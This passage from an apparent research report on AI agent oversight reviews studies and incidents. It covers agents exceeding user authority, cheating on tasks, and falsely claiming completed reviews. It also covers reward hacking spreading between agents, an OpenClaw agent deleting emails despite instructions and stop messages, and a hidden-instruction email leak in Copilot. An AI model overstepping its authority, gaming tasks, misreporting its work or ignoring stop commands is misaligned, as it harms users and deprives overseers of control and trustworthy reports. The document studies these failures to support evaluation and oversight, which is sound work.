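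Anthropic also argued that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced sudden jumps. But people don't all switch to a new model or change their habits on release day, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which smooths the curve further. The newsletter Latent Space observed that turn length dipped when the number of users doubled, then recovered when Opus 4.6 was released. That recovery could be a coincidence, but it weakens the smooth curve as evidence that capability was not the main cause.

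Records from inside Anthropic are more persuasive, though they have the same problem. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees got better results while intervening less, but this doesn't show that they could have intervened less in August, when the agent failed more often. They may have given it more freedom as it became more reliable.

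OpenAI's September figures are evidence against a large overhang on long tasks. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, many may have needed one. But some interventions may have been unnecessary, and the classifier's count does not distinguish them from those that saved the task. The builders in Pan and colleagues' study limited autonomy because they did not find their agents reliable enough, but they were describing 2025 models.

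A narrower version of the claim has better support. When people approve 97% of prompts for routine commands, many of those prompts probably delay the agent without improving the result. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who do not. But productive programmers may be more likely to choose auto mode, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer.

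A fair test of the overhang, the claim that agents can handle more autonomy than they exercise, would randomly assign the same tasks to agents with more and less autonomy. It would then compare finished work, serious errors and the time people spent on review. Without such a test, the overhang is plausible for programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. It is unproven for refunds, medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

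## Experiments on whether limits and human review work

Experiments can show whether people read the prompts they approve, which usage records cannot. The experimenter plants actions that people should refuse and checks whether they do. Researchers have also tested whether agents stay within the limits their users set, and have compared agents' reports with logs of what the agents did.

### Staying within granted authority

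In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that in 19.2% of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them. The team, mostly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and software.

For each task, the team wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions outside the instruction. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any of those actions, even if it finishes the task and nobody is harmed. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it reports the correct fix. If the online shop asks its agent to draft refunds for a clerk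 to handle and the agent pays one itself, it has also exceeded its authority, even if the shop owed the customer the money.

The team tested four models at low and high reasoning effort: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran every combination in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for 6,864 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs and agreed with a human about authority in 97 of the 100 runs that the human also checked. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. The rate also varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

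| Condition | Exceeded authority | Compared with | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure, such as a vague request | 23.5% | Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Overstepping causes no direct harm | 20.8% | Overstepping causes direct harm | 17.9% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing | 21.6% | Agent consulted the user | 14.0% |

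The differences for harm and reasoning effort are small enough to be chance, but the difference between ordinary pressure and malicious instructions is too large for that. A vendor that tests its agent only against attackers could therefore miss the more common problem, which is overstepping under ordinary pressure. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its limits.

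Agents overstepped less often when they asked the user, but asking may not be the reason, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to see. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still overstep in about 14% of runs. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, which real users don't always do.

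By design, the test environment left the unauthorised actions technically possible. The 19.2% therefore measures how agents treat a limit that exists only in words. It does not apply to a refund cap that the payment system enforces.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That rate applies only to tasks like theirs, which they built around situations known to cause trouble. In the paper's opening example, an invented agent deletes emails when its user has asked only for suggestions. OpenClaw did much the same to a real inbox in February, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Most requests to sort an inbox may contain no such difficulty. The rate could also be too low, because the judge looked only for actions on the team's list and would have missed an agent that overstepped in some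 other way.

Another test shows how much the rate depends on the situations tested. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave 16 models tasks containing a request from someone without the authority to make it. In 89 scenarios where that person was a relative or household member, agents acted on the request 40.3% of the time, and the rates for other senders were similar.

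### Whether a written prohibition helps

Many deployers set limits by writing them into the agent's instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks with no warning, with a short instruction to solve the task legitimately, and with a longer instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant failure. Auditors checked all 1,518 runs individually. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the longer instruction.

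A written prohibition is worth having because it removed about three quarters of the cheating. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instruction, and a warning increased cheating in four models, so a deployer cannot assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

### The argument that agents push humans out of the loop

Companies often answer such findings by promising that a person will review what the agent does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and deploy agents makes this review worse, and that long use also makes people worse at reviewing.

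The argument starts with how hard it is for users to review an agent's work. They have to approve its actions, check its choices and anticipate problems while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Repeated prompts cause approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong, and to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Interfaces that show the agent's processing do little to help users who have lost track of the task.

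In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are less prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with agents. A clerk who used to decide every refund can recognize a suspicious claim, but may lose that skill after a year of approving an agent's decisions. A new clerk may never acquire it.

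They add that companies can use people's responses to train later models. If reviewers approve bad actions out of fatigue, the next model could learn from those approvals that the actions are acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues support their account of working conditions better than their account of decline. Interviews with developers who supervise coding agents describe people treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. The evidence on decline comes largely from other kinds of automation, AI-assisted writing and self-reports. A direct test would measure how many bad actions the same reviewers catch before and after several months of working with an agent.

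The paper recommends improving human review rather than abandoning it. It recommends that developers add deliberate pauses at important decisions and design displays that help reviewers keep track. It also recommends that deployers rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and give them enough practice to keep their skills. A company could test each measure by planting the same bad actions with and without the measure in place.

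### How much reviewers catch

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent that attempted seven actions beyond what the task required, along with the required ones. One group reviewed the agent's actions as it worked, another wrote permission policies in advance, and a third used a setting labelled "AUTO". All three groups could receive prompts to approve an action.

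The 34 people in the review group approved 96 of the 238 prompts for excessive actions (40.3%). Review was still much better than letting everything through, and it rarely interfered with the agent's intended work. But a vendor with similar reviewers could truthfully claim that a person checks every action, even though about 40% of the actions that should be stopped would go ahead.

The AUTO group approved 46.1% of such prompts, and the policy group 66.8%. In the first sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than review did. The policy group had only 16 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. People who had written a policy may have assumed it had already dealt with anything dangerous. Whatever the reason, a buyer should not treat user-written rules as a substitute for review.

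These approval rates are for actions that people should have refused, so they are not comparable with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, which mostly covers harmless commands. The rates could be higher in a real workplace. Participants saw seven bad actions in one session, whereas a shop clerk might see one in a week of legitimate refunds and have stopped checking by then. The rates could also be lower, because the clerk knows the shop's customers and rules better than a participant knows an unfamiliar task.

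The experiment also suggests that asking real people for approval would help less than asking the simulated user did in Zhang and colleagues' test. If an agent proposed ten unauthorised actions, the simulated user would refuse all ten, but people like those in the review group would approve about four.

### Whether agents report their work truthfully

A reviewer who cannot follow every step relies on the agent's account of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough to fit in every model's context window, and the prompts did not pressure agents to exaggerate. The team counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line found only in that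 file.

Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unread 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or failed to mention the gap (27.5%). About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

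Models also differ in how their reports mislead. When Grok-4.6 left files unread, it falsely claimed a full review 10% of the time and simply left the gap out of its report 66% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never simply left the gap out, but it made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs. Counting only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look much more honest than Claude Opus 5, although Grok-4.6's reports misled more often.

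The false claims also concealed mistakes. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. In a further 1,200 runs, the team required or forbade agents to delegate work to helper agents. Requiring delegation increased the number of files read, but most of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

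The rate was lower in real use, though it was measured differently. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from actual conversations between developers and coding agents with the records of the work that preceded them. They found that 162 reports (37%, with a sampling error of about 4.5 points either way) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A claim that went further than the agent's evidence counted as unsupported, even if it wasn't false. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so the figure depends on how strictly those two read the claims.

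To see what such claims look like, Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of 339 disputed claims, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said this fixed the errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user found out only by restarting the server. Sorting out such a problem took 4.3 further user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time, excluding the user's reading and thinking time.

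Agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with limited time should check the claims of success.

Users' complaints confirm that agents also misreport their work outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent misstated what it had done. These data don't show how often this happens per task, because they cover only failures that users noticed and reported. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyzes 20,574 coding sessions, in which most misalignment between developers and agents wasted effort and reduced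 trust rather than causing damage.

Software can check many of these reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of typical false claims to compare each claim with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector needs the log, so an employer whose records contain only the agent's messages, as OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT agent do, could not use it to check whether the agent had done what it said.

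### Gray Swan's test of cheating

An agent can also report a success that it achieved by breaking the rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to a goal, without assuming that the model intends to deceive. All five leading models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. When the models were asked afterwards, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

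The security company Gray Swan has since tested cheating on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives, for 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

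| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest and lowest rates are too far apart to be chance, but a buyer should not read much into a gap of a few points. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also doesn't show where a model cheats. A model with a rate of 20% might cheat every time in five of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or one time in five in all of them. A deployer whose work resembles one of the scenarios would learn more from the results by environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

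Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate but harder for outsiders to examine. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model that rarely cheats can still behave badly in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material the agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest cheating rate in the tracker, but GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority more often than it did in all of Zhang and colleagues' paired comparisons.

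### From test rates to deployment

Researchers choose tasks likely to expose problems, since a test that every agent passed would reveal little. Suppose 2% of the messages to the shop's agent resemble the situations in Zhang and colleagues' test, and the agent oversteps in a fifth of those and in no others. Its overall rate would be 0.4%, not 19.2%. At 5,000 messages a month, the agent would still take 20 unauthorised actions. Making this estimate for a real shop requires knowing how often the difficult situations arise.

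The tests could also be too lenient in other ways. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, and an agent that works for hours has more chances to overstep. Most of these tests also study one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which copied each other's cheating. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low rate in tests of single agents is therefore weak evidence that a team of them will behave well, even if a reviewer catches the first offence.

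Simulated stakes could bias the results either way. A mock payment system moves no money, and a volunteer who approves a bad action does not have to explain it to an employer. Simulations also leave out the informal permissions found in real workplaces. For example, a clerk may have told the agent last month that small refunds for regular customers need no approval, but a judge who saw only today's instruction would record such a refund as a violation.

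Results for particular models go out of date fastest. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues published their results for GPT-5.6 Sol in October, and by mid-November Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Sol. A vendor that cites a test should therefore name the model version and harness tested, and say whether the product still uses both.

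Comparisons within an experiment carry over to other products better than the rates it measures. Three findings should hold for many products, though by different amounts: written prohibitions reduce cheating without ending it, reviewers miss some of what they should refuse, and claims of completion need checking. To measure its own miss rate, the shop could add to the ordinary refunds 50 that the clerk ought to refuse, with the payments disabled. If the clerk approved 20 of them, the shop could estimate the miss rate at 40%, give or take about 14 points. It would have to repeat the test when the clerk's workload changed, and test the agent again whenever the vendor replaced the model.

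## Incident reports and incident databases

Most of the experiments used simulated inboxes, shops and users, but a similar failure happened in a real inbox in February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini. The agent began deleting email although she had told it to wait for her approval, and she could not stop it from her phone.

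### The instruction, the stop command and the apology

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on his blog. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes compaction as compressing an agent's working material when its context window is full. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

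Her approval gate was therefore only a written instruction. A mail credential that allowed reading but not deleting would still have prevented deletion after compaction. Her trial on the toy inbox was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because if that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the trial could not have revealed a failure caused by compaction.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the agent's log, which would show whether her instruction was still in the text after compaction. Leftover "be proactive" instructions may also have contributed. Yue told another user that she had already deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

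The screenshot Yue posted shows four messages from her between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. In the first she asks what the agent is doing, and the last reads "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue said she could not stop it until she killed all the processes on the computer.

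A chat message is more text for the model to read, whereas killing a process ends the program whatever the model would do next. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model read her messages and carried on, or whether the software held them back until the task was finished. The first problem would call for a better model and the second for a change to the software, but a stop button that bypasses the model would work in both cases.

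When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied "I violated it", apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The model could have composed the apology from her message alone, because she had just told it that it had deleted emails without her approval. The reply therefore doesn't establish that the agent knew the rule when it deleted the emails, and it doesn't contradict her view that the rule had been lost. The promise gives little assurance unless someone changes the agent's code or permissions, because the next compaction could remove the promise too.

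### How two databases recorded the case

The AI Incident Database, a civil-society project, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both have entries on Yue's inbox. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that both take their cases from news articles.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and named editors handle the entries. Its entry on Yue, *Incident 1542* (2026), relies on a single Business Insider article, and words such as "reportedly" and "alleged" show that the editors are relaying a press account. The entry received its number on 18 June, 115 days after the event.

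The OECD's monitor is faster because software collects and classifies the news. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is dated 23 February, the day of the event. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for classing the case as an "incident", in which harm occurred, rather than a "hazard", in which harm plausibly could have occurred. The page carries a notice that the information should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

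For someone checking a claim about oversight, the two entries contain the following:

| Fact | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Agent connected to the inbox, no detail on its access | Nothing |
| Autonomy setting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Approval gate | An instruction to seek approval, lost in compaction | A "critical safety rule" that the agent ignored |
| Who noticed | Yue, by implication | Yue, by implication |
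| Time to stop | No duration, only that she ended it from the Mac mini | No duration, only that she had to intervene physically |
| Damage | The agent "attempted to delete" emails | "Hundreds" of emails deleted |
| Whether anyone undid the harm | Nothing | Nothing |
| Underlying model | Nothing | Nothing |

The entries disagree about whether Yue lost any email. Çıtak (2026) reported in a news article that more than 200 messages were lost, which fits the OECD's "hundreds". The entries also differ on the cause. "Ignored" suggests that the agent had the rule and disregarded it, while "lost" suggests that it no longer had the rule. The OECD's software used "ignored", even though Yue's own posts support "lost".

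Neither database has a separate field for approval gates, stopping or reversal. Any such facts appear only in the written descriptions, so a researcher cannot filter for every case in which a user failed to stop an agent. The AI Incident Database does have fields for who allegedly built and deployed the system and whom it harmed. For this incident, the harmed parties include "email account holders" in general, although the description mentions only Yue's account. The OECD's monitor classifies the incident under "IT infrastructure and hosting", which would confuse anyone counting incidents by industry.

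Editors sometimes put more detail into an entry's prose. AI Incident Database entry 1642 concerns an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that was trying to book gym classes for its user. The agent found that it could cancel other members' reservations, and it removed someone from a waiting list while testing this. The entry names the model and records that the agent, when asked to undo the removal, said it could not restore the person's place. These details are useful, but the agent's own statement is the only evidence that the harm could not be undone, and the gym's staff may have been able to restore the place.

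### Counts without a number of uses

Reliable totals for agent incidents are scarce. The entry on Yue became number 1542 in June, and the database's numbering has since passed 1,640, but it covers AI of every kind, not just agents. Bolt (2026) writes in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* that thousands more alleged AI-related security incidents have emerged since the summer, but cites no source.

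In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) plot agent incidents separately from the OECD's total, using a specialised 2026 collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*. The curve is captioned "agentic incidents", but they describe it in the text as covering both large language models and agents, so it may include a chatbot that leaks a password as well as an agent that deletes a database. Zhang and colleagues based their test of overstepping on 44 documented cases. That figure is narrower, but it is only a minimum because the team was collecting material for tasks.

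Counting entries is unreliable even within one database, because entries can overlap or combine several events. Five days after its first entry on Yue's case, the monitor added a second, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026). It covers deleted emails and hard drive data, as well as a flaw that let malicious websites take over agents. A third entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption* (2026), followed in March and covers deleted data and outages after updates. Yue's emails probably account for part of the second entry and perhaps part of the third.

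Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how often people use an agent, even if a database records every incident. Suppose a database has 40 cases for one agent, which people have used 40 million times, and four for another, which people have used 400,000 times. The first has one recorded incident per million uses and the second has one per 100,000, a rate ten times as high. Developers know roughly how often people use their agents, but the databases do not include those figures.

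News coverage also determines which cases get into the databases. Journalists had good reason to write about Yue, because her job is to keep AI under control and she described the event with a joke about defusing a bomb. An accountant who lost 200 emails might have told only a colleague. Failures that nobody notices are missing too. If the online shop's agent pays small refunds to people who aren't owed them, the shop may never find out. A rise in entries could therefore mean that agents are failing more often, that more people use them, or that editors have become more interested in the subject.

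A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. If a vendor had promised that this kind of agent always waits when its user tells it to, or that a message from a phone will stop it, Yue's experience would prove the vendor wrong, however rare such failures are. But a lack of entries does not show that a product is safe, since it may be little used or of no interest to the press.

Incidents are also a good source of tests. A deployer could fill an inbox with thousands of dummy emails, give an agent Yue's instruction, and count how often it deletes something after compaction. A hundred such runs would give a deletion rate for that model and inbox, which her case alone cannot.

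### What investigators need to know

Public entries also rarely explain why an agent failed. To address this, Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back to supervision and company practice. They sort causes into system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something or makes a wrong decision. "Cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

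In Yue's case the framework would produce at least these hypotheses:

| Type of factor | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Compaction removed her instruction | The agent's working text before and after compaction |
| Contextual | A leftover instruction told the agent to be proactive | The agent's instruction files as they were that day |
| Contextual | The agent had more access than the task required | The scope of its email credential |
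| Cognitive | The model still had her instruction and deleted emails anyway | The model's full input just before the first deletion |

More than one of these can be true. For example, her access settings explain how the agent could delete email, but not why it did.

Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. They say an incident report should include the exact model and system version, the tools and what they could do, and logs with personal details removed. In case an investigator asks, the company should also keep complete logs, a history of changes to the agent, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the incident, which would show how many emails Yue lost.

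Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate. The model's written reasoning might help, though they caution that such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

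Investigators have to move quickly because providers may keep logs only briefly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, kept none for some customers. Under a 30-day limit, a provider would have deleted its logs from 23 February almost three months before Yue's case received its database number. A user who runs an agent on her own computer may have local copies, but a customer of a hosted product often depends on the vendor for records.

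Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a more detailed format in September 2026, based on input from 23 experts. It is designed for security incidents, in which someone attacks an agent, but they suggest that the part describing the agent could be used for other incidents too. The format adds items that matter less for a chatbot, including whose identity and permissions the agent was using, everything it read from or wrote to its memory, and the chain of people and agents that passed the task along.

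The most useful addition for checking companies' claims is the distinction between theoretical autonomy, which the design allows, and effective autonomy, which the agent exercised during the incident. Yue's agent could always delete email without approval. Its effective autonomy was low on the toy inbox, where it only made suggestions, and rose abruptly on the real inbox, while its theoretical autonomy stayed the same. The format also separates the tools an agent has from those it used. A company that reports only how its agent normally behaves leaves out the agent's theoretical autonomy.

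The format is preliminary, and its designers have not settled which items should be mandatory. It has no item for whether people reversed the damage or how long they took to stop the agent, although timestamps in the logs might show the latter. The designers also recommend that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text, to protect privacy. That would make incidents easier to count, but in the two public databases nearly everything useful about Yue's case was in the free text. A form without a category for failed stop commands would not record that one had failed.

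Detailed reports carry their own risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could provoke an incident to make a company disclose secrets in its report, and that a compromised agent might alter the logs. Companies also have little incentive to publish their mistakes, so whether they report them depends largely on whether the law requires it.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

The title of the OECD's entry calls Yue's agent "rogue", which suggests it escaped from its user. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects that such language hides the developers, deployers and users whose decisions gave the agent its power. In his main example, an agent at the software company PocketOS broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given.

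FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson went further at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. In the remarks Bolt quotes, he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. He said AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, but that in many cases the audit trails showed "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared agents to a hammer and said the person wielding it should face the consequences.

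Ferguson's argument that people are responsible for an agent's actions doesn't depend on any log, because they can be responsible whether or not the agent followed instructions. His claim about the audit trails does depend on logs, but in the published quotations he names no case and cites no record. Bolt mentions that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer. But he describes the breach as a failure by the people responsible for monitoring and stopping the agents, and failing to stop an agent is different from instructing it. Pustozerova and colleagues write that in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

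Both descriptions could be accurate. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan attributes the Hugging Face breach to "improperly sandboxed hacker bots". Staff who tell an agent to break into a test system have told it to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so whether it "did what it was told" depends on how precisely one describes the instruction.

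Yue's case is a clear counterexample to Ferguson's account if he meant it to cover agents generally, because her agent did the opposite of what she told it to do. It also supports Brinsa's complaint, because she gave the agent the power to delete email from her real inbox, and OpenClaw's design left her without a working way to stop it from her phone. An investigator who looks for a fault in the model because the agent was called "rogue", or for a bad prompt because it was called "instructed", could overlook the email credential, which was the easiest thing to change.

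Ferguson's position on liability is narrower than the hammer comparison suggests. Brinsa notes that in 2024 Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that a developer should not be liable just for making something others could misuse. US hacking law is also difficult to apply. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to show if an agent chose the target. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found that lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether to rely on that statute, the FTC's powers or new legislation.

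Zweifel-Keegan believes Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard", under which companies will need logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions. This is a forecast, because no rule, statute or court decision yet supports Ferguson's view, as Brinsa points out. Five days after the speech, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide investigation, which Zweifel-Keegan says reportedly covers agents that operated outside their sandboxes. The investigation could give the FTC the instructions, permissions and logs for those cases. If the FTC published them, outsiders could check Ferguson's claim.

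## Testing whether an agent's actions can be undone

Neither incident database records whether Summer Yue got her emails back. Vendors' answer to such cases is rollback. Replit, whose agent builds apps for people who may not be programmers, told customers in *Checkpoints and rollbacks* that "you never have to worry about losing your work". A buyer can test such a promise by breaking something on purpose and trying to restore it. The result the buyer should expect depends first on the kind of action.

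### Reversing, compensating and neither

If an agent edits a file under version control, anyone can restore the earlier version exactly. If the online shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop can ask for the money back, but this only compensates for the mistake and doesn't reverse it, because the fees, the delay and an annoyed customer remain. If the agent emails a password to a stranger, the shop can change the password, but it cannot undo what the stranger has already read or done with the old one.

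*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions in much the same way. It traces the idea to the 1987 "saga" pattern, in which each step of a long database job has a matching step that cancels it.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person or company responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. The same action can therefore be reversible in one place and final in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but not in Safari.

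Classifying actions as reversible or irreversible takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi's registry classes 115 of 536 agent tools as "irreversible", but when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists every movement of funds as irreversible, while a shop might treat a refund as something it can compensate for. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible also depends on how one defines the term.

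### How rollback works

Five mechanisms do most of the work, and products often combine them:

- A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. To save space, many systems store only what has changed since the previous snapshot. Restoring one returns everything in it to that moment, including things the agent never touched.
- A transaction log records each change as it happens. With the log and an older copy, an administrator can rebuild a database as it was at a chosen second. If the log also holds the old values, the administrator can reverse selected changes and leave the rest.
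- Staged changes wait in a list until someone reviews and applies them. Until then there is nothing to undo. Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases, offers this for changes to a customer's setup, according to its employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.
- With delayed execution, the system accepts a command but carries it out later. When a customer deletes a storage volume in Railway's dashboard, the software schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and the customer can cancel it until then.
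- A separate backup sits in another place, under credentials the agent does not have. What matters is the agent's effective permission. If its key can delete both the database and the backups, one bad command can remove both.

Engineers judge a restore by how much recent work it lost and how long it took. They call the targets for these the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. A company with hourly snapshots might set the first at one hour and the second at 30 minutes.

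### A restore after 200 changes and 30 emails

Suppose the shop takes a snapshot every hour on the hour. At 9:40 its agent puts wrong delivery addresses on 200 orders and emails 30 of the customers about them. Meanwhile, staff and customers make one legitimate change a minute. A clerk notices the problem at 10:10, and the shop immediately stops accepting changes.

| Method | The 200 orders | Legitimate changes erased | The 30 emails |
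|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 10:00 snapshot | Still wrong | 10 | Still sent |
| Restore the 9:00 snapshot | Correct as of 9:00 | 70 | Still sent |
| Use the log to rebuild the database as of just before 9:40 | Correct | 30 | Still sent |
| Reverse only the agent's changes | Correct, unless someone has since edited the same order | None | Still sent |

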